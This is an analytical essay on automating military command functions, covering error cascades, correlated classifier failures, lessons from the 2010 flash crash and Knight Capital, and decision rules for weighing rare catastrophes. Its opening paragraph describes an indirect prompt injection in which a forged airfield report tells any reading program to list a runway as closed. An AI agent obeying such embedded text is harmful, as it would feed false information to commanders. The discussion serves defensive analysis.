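Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An agent looks up documents while it works, and the model reads their contents as text, just as it reads its instructions. Someone who can get a sentence into one of those documents may therefore be able to give the agent an order. In the air headquarters, a forged airfield report might include a line telling any program that reads it to list the main runway as closed. The report would have the right format and plausible values,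 so an automatic format check would pass it. Richard and colleagues note that such checks do not establish that the content is safe. The attack's success rate is hard to measure because it depends on the wording and on what else the agent retrieves.

### From a wrong label to a wrong plan

Simpson and colleagues consider sense-making a lower risk than decision-making, because people add context to the results before they act. That is true when people can see how uncertain a result is, but this information is easily lost. Suppose a classifier labels a radar track as a tanker aircraft with 80 per cent confidence, and the shared map shows a tanker symbol without that figure. A second program, which is right in 80 per cent of cases, infers from the tanker that bombers are on the way. A third, equally accurate, works out which airfield they will attack. If each step depends on the one before,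 the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, but the commander's map shows the threatened airfield with no sign of that uncertainty.

Planners then move fighters to defend that airfield, the airlift schedule diverts transports away from it, and the draft courses of action all assume an attack there. The agreement between the plans looks like confirmation, but they all rest on one radar track. Comparing more plans will not expose the mistake if they all start from it.

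Agents can make the problem worse in two ways, which Richard and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical system that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea. At a change of watch, the system passes on its earlier inferences together with observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell how reliable the picture is. It also chooses which sensors to query based on where it assesses the gaps to be, so it may stop checking a stretch of sea that it has wrongly classed as empty. In the civilian studies they review, long-running agents tended to fail through an accumulation of small mistakes rather than a single wrong answer.

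### Do several algorithms protect one another?

Simpson and colleagues say sense-making will probably need separate algorithms for video, pictures, documents and other data. They call this arrangement robust because, if one algorithm misses something critical, the others are less likely to miss it too.

The arithmetic looks encouraging at first. Suppose three classifiers examine the same object and each misses 5 per cent of real targets. If the misses are independent, all three miss together in 0.05³ of cases, which is 0.0125 per cent. But suppose a tenth of each classifier's misses have a cause that affects all three. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, *β*. If *q* is the rate at which each classifier misses, the chance that all three miss is roughly

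*P* = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]³

With *β* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, the first term is 0.5 per cent and the second is about 0.009 per cent. The total is about forty times the figure that assumes independence.

| Share of misses with a common cause | All three miss | Targets missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | about 1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 51 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

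Adding more classifiers barely helps. With ten of them and *β* still at 0.1, the headquarters still misses 0.5 per cent of targets, because the common cause makes all ten fail together. The figures also assume that the headquarters acts when any one classifier raises an alarm, so it acts on all their false alarms too. If it waits for two out of three to agree, it will miss about 0.7 per cent of targets even when the errors are independent.

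Common causes are easy to find. Three image models may have been trained on the same pictures. If those showed mostly desert, as Maven's did, all three would probably do worse elsewhere. The models may also share a satellite feed, a supplier or a foundation model, and the same fog may obscure all their images. The enemy will also try to raise *β*. A decoy tank with a heater and a metal frame can fool infrared and radar at once, and a false radio message about the tank's supposed unit could fool the program that reads intercepts.

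Using different kinds of sensor gives some protection, because a decoy that has to fool three of them costs more to build. But algorithms that handle different material do not necessarily back one another up. If only the video shows the missile launcher, the program that reads documents cannot catch the video program's mistake. To know how well the algorithms back one another up, someone would have to measure how often they fail on the same cases, and Simpson and colleagues give no such figure.

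Errors are most likely to coincide when every unit runs the same program. Imagine fifty missile-defence batteries and an allied aircraft with an unfamiliar radar signature. If fifty human crews each have an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for an enemy, on average one crew will get it wrong, and the chance that all fifty do is practically zero. If the batteries instead run identical software with the same 2 per cent error rate on the same radar picture, the average is still one error, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all fifty get it wrong at once. Real crews are not fully independent either, because they share training and doctrine.

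A language model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings that users expect to be repeatable, but this variation does not make its errors independent. Richard and colleagues warn that the usual calculations overstate certainty when errors are correlated. Running one model ten times and taking the most common answer will reduce random errors, but it will not correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

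### Harm faster than intervention: two cases from the stock market

If a fault does harm at a rate *h*, and people need time to notice it, diagnose it and stop it, the total harm is

*H* = *h* × (*t*ₙₒₜᵢ𝒸ₑ + *t*_diagnose + *t*_stop)

Faster software raises *h* without shortening any of the three times. There is no public record of a war that went wrong this way, so writers on military automation usually take their examples from financial markets. Two cases have detailed official findings. In both, the program at fault followed fairly simple rules and did not depend on machine learning.

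The first is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

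The rule contained a feedback loop. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, but volume can rise without more people wanting to own the contracts, because it also counts those that dealers pass rapidly between themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast intermediaries in this market never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000. At 2:45:28, buyers' orders had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

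An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Simpson and colleagues use such crashes as an analogy for a war between two highly automated militaries, in which stability is lost in milliseconds. They say the crashes' causes are so complex that they are still unknown. But the E-mini's fall took about thirteen minutes, and the regulators traced it in detail, although later researchers have disputed parts of their account.

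The second case involved a single company, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and they had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that turned the old function on.

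When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept resending buy and sell orders that it had already completed. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

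Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up. Their monitoring tool lagged under the load, did not display the limits and could not stop the orders, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router. The technology team tried to fix the fault while it ran by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This switched on the old function there too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

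### What carries over to war

The mistakes at Knight Capital could also happen in a military headquarters. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but could not tell what, the system kept acting while they looked for the cause, and their first repair spread the fault. The flash crash shows that a program can also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its owner asked, because of its effect on everyone else.

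Markets, however, have protections that war lacks. One exchange ran all trading in the E-mini, so it could pause every participant at once, but nobody can do that to two opposing air forces. A commander can build a pause into his own side's software, but an incoming missile at five times the speed of sound would cover about eight kilometres during a five-second pause. Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades in 286 securities, by an early SEC count, though FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many other trades at badly depressed prices stood. Mistaken missile strikes, such as those by American Patriot batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003, cannot be reversed.

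Shutting down is also safer in trading than in war. FOW notes that some firms' systems shut themselves down during the crash, which gave people time to check whether the prices were real. A missile-defence battery that shuts itself down under attack leaves a city undefended. Once a market has fallen too far, buyers can profit from the low prices, and their buying pushes prices back up. In war, however, an enemy who sees a headquarters malfunctioning will try to prolong the malfunction, and a government that has lost a city may retaliate.

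Much of war moves more slowly than market trading. Crews need hours to load and fly a strike, and somebody may catch the error in that time. The market cases are therefore a better guide to missile defence and cyber operations than to airlift or bombing campaigns. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* predicts that automated weapons will make it possible for forces to kill their own side far faster than people could intervene, and gives this as a reason for militaries to keep people in the decision as a fail-safe. An error in one battery with twelve interceptors could cause at most twelve wrong shots, which would be terrible, but an error across a network of fifty such batteries could cause six hundred.

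### Can good organisation prevent these accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves people little chance to intervene. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* applies this theory to command and classes machine-learning algorithms as tightly coupled.

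Perrow's two properties call for opposite remedies. Complexity favours giving authority to the people closest to the problem, who can see its odd details, while tight coupling favours central control, so that the response is immediate. Perrow doubted that delegation would work in a system with both properties, because people on the spot cannot foresee what their repair will do elsewhere. This fairly describes Knight's technicians, who did not foresee the effect of removing the new code.

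Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, replied that some complex and tightly coupled systems run for years with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend: independent backup channels, authority for the people nearest the danger, a strong safety culture, constant training, the study of near-misses and the simulation of failures. The Knight findings partly support their view. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, which suggests that it was not inevitable. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk generated automated quotes from leftover test data. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

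Bourrier (2011) points out that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents, as he himself held, and that the high-reliability concept is just as narrow. The original high-reliability researchers also decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable. Studying only successful organisations cannot show that their practices caused the success, because failed ones may have followed the same practices. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) objects that the debate confuses reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, as the program that sold E-minis in 2010 did, but the specification may be dangerous.

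The high-reliability practices are still worth having, but several are less effective in high-intensity war. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise landings every day, but a theatre headquarters may never have fought a capable enemy. Backup channels help less when they run the same software as the main ones. Giving the person on the spot authority to act helps only if that person has time to use it.

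A designer may be able to do more about coupling. An airlift schedule can wait ten minutes while a loadmaster checks it, and a headquarters can require a second, independent source before an inference goes on the shared map. Each delay does little harm and gives someone a chance to catch a mistake. Missile defence cannot wait ten minutes. The designer can instead limit how many interceptors the software may fire before a person confirms that the targets are real, but must accept that a large enough volley will exhaust the limit.

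## How should a rare catastrophe be weighed against a steady gain?

The simplest way to compare the two is expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose automating a function gains *g* each time a headquarters uses it, but adds Δ*p* to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost *L*. Automating then pays when

*g* > Δ*p* × *L*, or Δ*p* < *g*/*L*

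If each use gains 1 unit and a catastrophe loses 100,000, the use breaks even when it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. On average, each use gains half a unit if the added chance is 1 in 200,000 and loses one unit if it is 1 in 50,000.

The change in risk matters because the alternative to a machine is a person, who also makes mistakes. If a program would cause 3 catastrophes per 100,000 uses, and the staff who do the job now would cause 5 per 100,000, automating the job lowers the risk and keeps the gain, even though the program is imperfect.

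People sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. In March 2026, in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistook all three for enemies. The US Navy has also shot down one of its own jets, which investigators blamed on a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). These cases show that the human error rate is above zero, but the rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published the number of correct decisions.

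### What a figure of 99 per cent means

Simpson and colleagues ask whether 99 per cent confidence is enough to automate deadly force. The answer depends on the stakes. If a correct action gains *g* and a mistaken one loses *L*, acting is better than doing nothing only when 0.99*g* > 0.01*L*, so the loss must be less than 99 times the gain. Firing at a suspected supply lorry might meet that condition, but a strike that could start a war almost certainly would not.

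This calculation also assumes that the 99 per cent is a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the predictions to which the program gives 99 per cent, 99 per cent turn out to be correct. An accuracy rate, the share of all cases that a program gets right, can be a poor guide to any particular case because it combines easy and hard ones.

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 radar tracks, a program makes 10 mistakes on 9,800 routine flights and 90 on 200 unfamiliar objects. It is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but only 55 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar objects. If it reports 99 per cent confidence for every track, it looks calibrated over the whole test. A commander is most likely to need its help with the unfamiliar objects.

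The calculation behind a small probability can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a catastrophe is

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(catastrophe | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose engineers calculate the risk of catastrophe as 1 in a million per use, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, just above the break-even point of 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so having a second team check the engineers' assumptions might help, but a more precise calculation would not.

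### Many uses and rare events

A risk that looks acceptable once may not be acceptable a hundred times. If each use fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 decisions each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. At the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that US Army leaders hope for, a risk of only 1 in 100,000 per decision leads to the same chance after 100 hours.

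If each of 100 decisions has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a common cause would make them all fail together, the chance of any failure is 1 per cent, which is lower than if they failed independently. Independent errors are therefore more dangerous when a single mistake is enough for catastrophe, such as a missile fired at a nuclear power's capital, while shared errors are more dangerous when catastrophe takes many mistakes at once.

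Rare events cause a different problem for warning systems. Imagine a program that detects 99 per cent of surprise attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of peaceful days. An attack comes on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days the results would be:

| | Days | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 |
| No attack | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

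Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are real. Both of the program's error rates are 1 per cent, but peaceful days are so common that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

The result depends heavily on how common the event is. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counts 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or one every 1.91 years on average. If an equally good program only had to warn of a new war anywhere in the world, about 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct, which is better but still leaves most of them false.

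An alarm that is right 1 per cent of the time is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of attack a hundredfold. It justifies waking the staff or moving aircraft out of the open, which take little effort and are easy to undo, but not launching missiles. If a second system with the same error rates also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 per cent. If both systems read the same satellite feed, the second alarm may add almost no information.

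### Why the average can mislead

Expected value works well for a delivery company deciding how often to service its vans, because the company knows roughly how often vans break down, no breakdown costs a thousand times more than the others, and the company survives each one. A theatre headquarters may have none of these advantages.

The designers of an automated missile defence system do not know how likely it is to start a war by mistake. No force has a record of wars that its software started by mistake, and the record of wars that people started does not show how much risk a machine would add. Designers still need an estimate, because keeping people in charge also carries an uncertain risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

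The size of the loss may be even harder to estimate than its probability. Clauset finds that the sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the number of wars falls only slowly as size increases. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds *x* deaths is roughly proportional to

*P*(deaths > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−0.53)

Under this formula, wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about three times as much to the expected death toll as the step before, and the sum grows without limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The median war in Clauset's data killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. That one war adds 175,000 deaths to the average across all 95 wars.

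Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar result from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The curve they fitted also has an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore capped the curve at the world's population and calculated its mean, which they call the "shadow mean". For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, rescaled to today's population, the shadow mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the average of the recorded conflicts. The recorded average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that the curve allows.

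Critics accept much of this but dispute what it implies about the future. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat objects that Cirillo and Taleb assume one unchanging process for two millennia, from Roman formations to nuclear weapons, and count only the dates and sizes of wars as evidence. If huge wars had become five times rarer in 1945, it would take centuries of such data to detect the change. Spagat would include other evidence, such as the spread of trade and democracy. Taleb had attacked Steven Pinker's book on the decline of violence. Pinker replied that he never claimed the mean had changed and that he wrote in the book that power laws have no calculable mean.

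Statistical tests have not settled whether war has declined. Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, and calculates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another hundred years or so to rule out luck. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that does not assume a particular curve and found changes around 1910 and 1950, among other dates. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in raw battle deaths, but a probable decline for many sizes of war after adjusting for population.

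This dispute is mostly about how often very large wars happen. A designer has more reason to care how large a war may become once it has started, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that a war's intensity was about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The sample included only 22 wars between states or outside a state's own territory, so this difference is less certain than the general pattern. Even so, a designer who assumes that a mistaken strike would do only as much harm as a border skirmish could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

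A force also cannot recover from some losses. Suppose each use of a system makes a force 10 per cent stronger, except that 1 use in 100 destroys it. Expected strength then grows by 8.9 per cent per use (1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089). After 100 uses, the average strength across many such forces, counting destroyed ones as zero, has grown about 5,000-fold. But 63 per cent of the forces have been destroyed, and after 500 uses fewer than 1 in 100 would be left. The average is high only because the surviving forces have become so strong, and a country with one army cannot spread its risk across many to obtain that average.

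*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) therefore separates local, recoverable harm, which suits ordinary cost-benefit analysis, from systemic and irreversible ruin, which it says to avoid at all costs. That advice is sensible when one option is safe, but in war both may lead to ruin, because a force that refuses to automate could lose its airfields to missiles that its staff were too slow to stop. An extremely large loss *L* can also make the break-even probability so small that it forbids almost everything, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this problem does not arise for advanced AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The objection does have some force when the risk is a remote chance that an airlift program starts a war.

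### Other ways to choose

**Minimax regret** is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from a decision in a given scenario and the loss from the best decision for that scenario. The designer picks the option whose worst regret across the scenarios is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains why infrastructure planners prefer this to minimising the worst loss. If one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does, minimising the worst loss makes the choice depend entirely on that scenario, even though the choice hardly affects it. Regret leaves out the damage that no decision could have prevented. But the rule gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so whoever writes the list of scenarios has a great deal of influence over the answer.

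A designer can set a ceiling on the probability of ruin and seek the largest gain below it. The ceiling should cover the whole war. If a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin over 10,000 engagements, each engagement can carry a risk of only about 1 in 10 million. This keeps repeated small risks from adding up to an unacceptable one, but it rules out any gain that would break the limit, however large. It also requires an estimate of a tiny probability, which trials can rarely provide. If every option exceeds the ceiling, the rule gives no way to choose among them.

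**Robust decision-making** tests each option against many models of the world to find one that does acceptably well in most of them. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), built 100 models from the published literature, derived a policy from each, and ranked the policies by their worst regret across the scenarios. A military designer could do the same with models of 100 different enemies. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says such methods show which strategies are least sensitive to wrong assumptions, but warns that choosing by the worst outcome alone is often too conservative. The work is also expensive, and 100 models built by one staff college may all leave out the same surprise.

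Simpson and colleagues adopt Taleb's approach, **convexity**, which considers how a system responds to variation. Suppose a battery can stop 12 missiles a day. If 12 arrive every day, none gets through. If 8 and 16 arrive on alternate days, the average is still 12, but 4 get through on each bad day. If 4 and 20 arrive instead, 8 get through on each bad day. The battery is fragile because more variation around the same average does more harm. A convex system has a limited loss and a larger possible gain, so variation helps it. For example, an intelligence section could try ten search programs on archived footage, spending a week's work on each. Nine may be useless, but the tenth may find a hidden fuel depot.

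A "barbell" strategy combines very safe choices with small, bold ones and avoids those in between. In the air headquarters, the staff might experiment freely with software that searches archives, keep machines away from approving strikes on other states, and refuse any arrangement that usually helps but has no limit on the harm it could do. This gives up the steady gain that the options in between would have brought. The strategy works only if the bold choices really do carry small risks. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cascade from the tactical level to the strategic one. If a sorting program's mistake leads to a strike, the possible loss was much larger than its designers thought.

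Convexity helps identify risks, but does not by itself determine how much gain to give up for how much safety. The regret table is more definite, and the two missile cases that Simpson and colleagues describe show how it works.

### Defending against a missile

Simpson and colleagues suggest that defence against a volley of hypersonic missiles may justify full machine control, because doing nothing would be so harmful. In the earlier example, the staff need five minutes to decide and have three. Suppose a missile that hits its target does 1,000 units of harm, and shooting down an airliner by mistake does 300. The numbers in this case and the second one are invented.

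| Who decides | Regret if the track is a missile | Regret if it is an airliner | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fires alone | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Person must approve | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The machine is the better choice under minimax regret. The person avoids shooting down the airliner here only because they are too slow to shoot at anything. The machine also has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 300/1,300, or 23 per cent.

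The 2003 Iraq war offers a rough check. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile-defence system after that war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. They also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those flights would have picked out about 410 of them along with the nine missiles. The board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected eventually.

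With the invented weights, stopping nine missiles prevents 9,000 units of harm, as much as 30 mistaken shoot-downs would cause. Two mistaken shoot-downs cause 600. Automation was therefore well justified if human operators would have been too slow to stop any of the missiles. The system operated largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to nine missiles in 30 days, and advised giving operators more control. It also wanted a better system for identifying friendly aircraft and safe corridors for their return. Changes like these could avoid much of the table's 300 units of harm from a mistaken shoot-down without adding the 1,000 from a missile that gets through.

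Several assumptions would reverse the answer:

- **The person has more time.** If a person can approve the shot in time in more than 70 per cent of cases, the expected regret of waiting falls below 300.
- **The airliner costs more.** If it belongs to a neutral country that would then join the war, the mistake might cost 5,000 units. The machine's worst regret is then the larger one.
- **People make the same mistake.** A person who is fast enough to stop the missile is also fast enough to shoot down the airliner, as the three F-15s in Kuwait suggest. This would swing the answer back towards the machine.

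Firing faster does not help if nobody has detected the threat. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an attack in March 2026 that killed six American soldiers at a port. Radar never detected the drone, which struck about 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced an "all clear". A better radar might have saved the soldiers, but automating the decision to fire would not have.

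### Approving a missile attack

In the attack case, suppose that an hour's delay lets a fleeting target escape, which loses 50 units, and that an unjustified strike loses 10,000. Suppose also that people who use the hour catch four out of five mistaken assessments. Their expected loss when an assessment is mistaken then falls to 2,000.

| Who decides | Regret if the strike is justified | Regret if it is not | Worst regret |
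|---|---|---|---|
| Machine approves at once | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People take an hour | 50 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Minimax regret now favours people by a wide margin. Expected value also favours them, unless the machine's assessment is wrong in fewer than about 1 case in 161. A calibrated confidence of 99.5 per cent would therefore be enough to justify using the machine, but 99 per cent would not. If the unjustified strike could lead to a war with a loss of a million units, the machine would have to be wrong in fewer than 1 case in 16,000. Nobody knows which of these losses is more realistic, so a designer should not base the decision on the difference between 99 and 99.5 per cent.

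The case for people depends on them catching the software's mistakes. If they approve everything it recommends, their regret for an unjustified strike is also 10,000, and the hour's delay achieves nothing. The machine would then be the better choice, though it would be better to fix the review.

A much larger loss from delay can also reverse the answer. Suppose the target is a launcher that may be about to fire a nuclear missile, and that waiting would result in a loss of 100,000 units if it is. The worst regret from waiting is now ten times the worst regret from an immediate strike, so minimax regret favours the machine. But if the warning comes from a program like the one described earlier, whose warnings are right about 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss is about 9,900 units if the machine strikes at once and only about 3,000 if people wait. If the other state would answer a mistaken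 strike with nuclear weapons, the loss from that mistake could also exceed 100,000 units, and minimax regret would favour people again.

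## How can the functions be sorted by how much control a machine may have?

A regret table needs a loss for every outcome, and nobody has reliable figures for most command functions, so designers also use coarser methods. The oldest compare people with machines. One that the American research institute RAND published in 2021 compares the problem with the software, and those in safety standards are based on how much harm the software could do. Each method leaves out something that matters in a headquarters, but together they make a usable procedure.

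### Rules that compare people with machines

In a 1951 study of air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reproduces the list.

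Much of the human column is out of date, since software now perceives patterns and recalls facts very well. The list also doesn't account for the amount of work. Following it would mean giving satellite pictures to human analysts, who are too few to look at them all. Dickerson and colleagues found that few of the 123 later sources they reviewed mention the list by name. Most of those sources still share its general conclusion that machines should do the routine work and people should make the decisions.

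*Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (Abbass, 2019) describes three rules for static allocation that Rouse and Rouse defined. Hussein Abbass also co-wrote the 2021 paper by Simpson and colleagues.

The comparison rule assigns each function to people or software, whichever performs it better. On the DASH 3 figures, planning would go to the software. But the rule is based on the number of mistakes, regardless of their consequences. Suppose software gets 1 per cent of strike approvals wrong and people get 2 per cent wrong. If the people's mistakes are mostly refusals that let a target escape, and the software's are mostly strikes on the wrong country, people are the better choice even though they make more mistakes.

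Under the leftover rule, engineers automate everything they can and people do the rest. Simpson and colleagues criticise much the same idea. The remaining tasks may not make a sensible job. In the air headquarters, an officer might watch a screen for six hours and then have to identify the one radar track that the software could not, without having looked at any of the ordinary ones. Many of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed advise against automating every task that can be automated.

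The economic rule is to automate a function only if the benefit exceeds the cost. It suits airlift fairly well, because planners can estimate what a late delivery costs. For a function that could start a war, the decision depends on the break-even probability, which nobody can measure.

Abbass has three objections to all of these rules. They assume that the person or machine that suits a function at the start of a mission will suit it throughout. They treat people as if they were machines, which can leave people with dull work. And they let the designer decide everything without input from the operators, who must live with the result.

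Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title mocks the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that giving one person's task to a machine also changes other people's work. When software starts labelling pictures, for example, the analysts start checking labels. They need to know which pictures the model learned from and when to distrust it, and they get less practice at reading pictures themselves. A fair comparison has to include this new work. The criticism provides no rule for choosing which functions to automate, but it is a good reason to write out the remaining human job before approving any allocation.

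### RAND's comparison of problems and software

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, start from the problem. The US Air Force's research laboratory had asked RAND where AI could help with command. The team drew up ten characteristics that make a problem hard and rated each from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). They did this for ten games and test environments used in AI research, and for ten real command processes. Three examples show the scale:

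| Characteristic | What a high rating means | Chess | Daily air attack plan | Nuclear retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | Little time to respond | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rate of environment change | Past experience soon goes out of date | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Problem complexity | Very many situations and possible actions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducibility | The problem is hard to split into parts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
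| Data availability | Data is scarce or unrepresentative | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | Other signals hide the important ones | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Randomness of outcomes | The same action can have different effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity of goals | It is hard to say what a good result is | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Incomplete information | Much about the situation or enemy is unknown | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Risks and benefits | A great deal is at stake | 0 | 3 | 4 |

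Across the ten games, only 30 per cent of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93 per cent for the command processes. The typical game had two or three of the ten difficulties, while the typical command process had nine. Operational tempo was the only difficulty rated higher on average in the games. A program that beats every human at chess has a fixed board, perfect information and unlimited practice, none of which a headquarters has.

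The next step is to rate the software. The team chose eight capabilities and gave each candidate program a rating from 0 to 4 for each one:

- **Computational efficiency:** the time and memory needed grow slowly as the problem gets larger.
- **Data efficiency:** the program needs few examples.
- **Soundness:** it returns only valid answers.
- **Optimality:** its answers are close to the best possible.
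- **Robustness:** it still gives reasonable answers, or fails gently, when something unexpected happens.
- **Learning:** it improves through training or experience.
- **Explainability:** an expert can understand why it gave an answer.
- **Assuredness:** an expert can establish that it works as intended.

To connect the two lists, the team asked a panel of AI researchers to rate how important each capability is for each characteristic, on a nine-point scale. After rating all 80 pairs, the panel members saw one another's answers, discussed them online and rated the pairs again. They judged the capability "extremely important" to the characteristic in 36 pairs. Robustness was essential for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven, but optimality for only one, the level of risk.

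Let *p*ᵢ be the problem's rating on characteristic *i*, and *s*ⱼ the program's rating on capability *j*. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the panel judged the pair extremely important and 0 if not. The program's suitability score is then

*S* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

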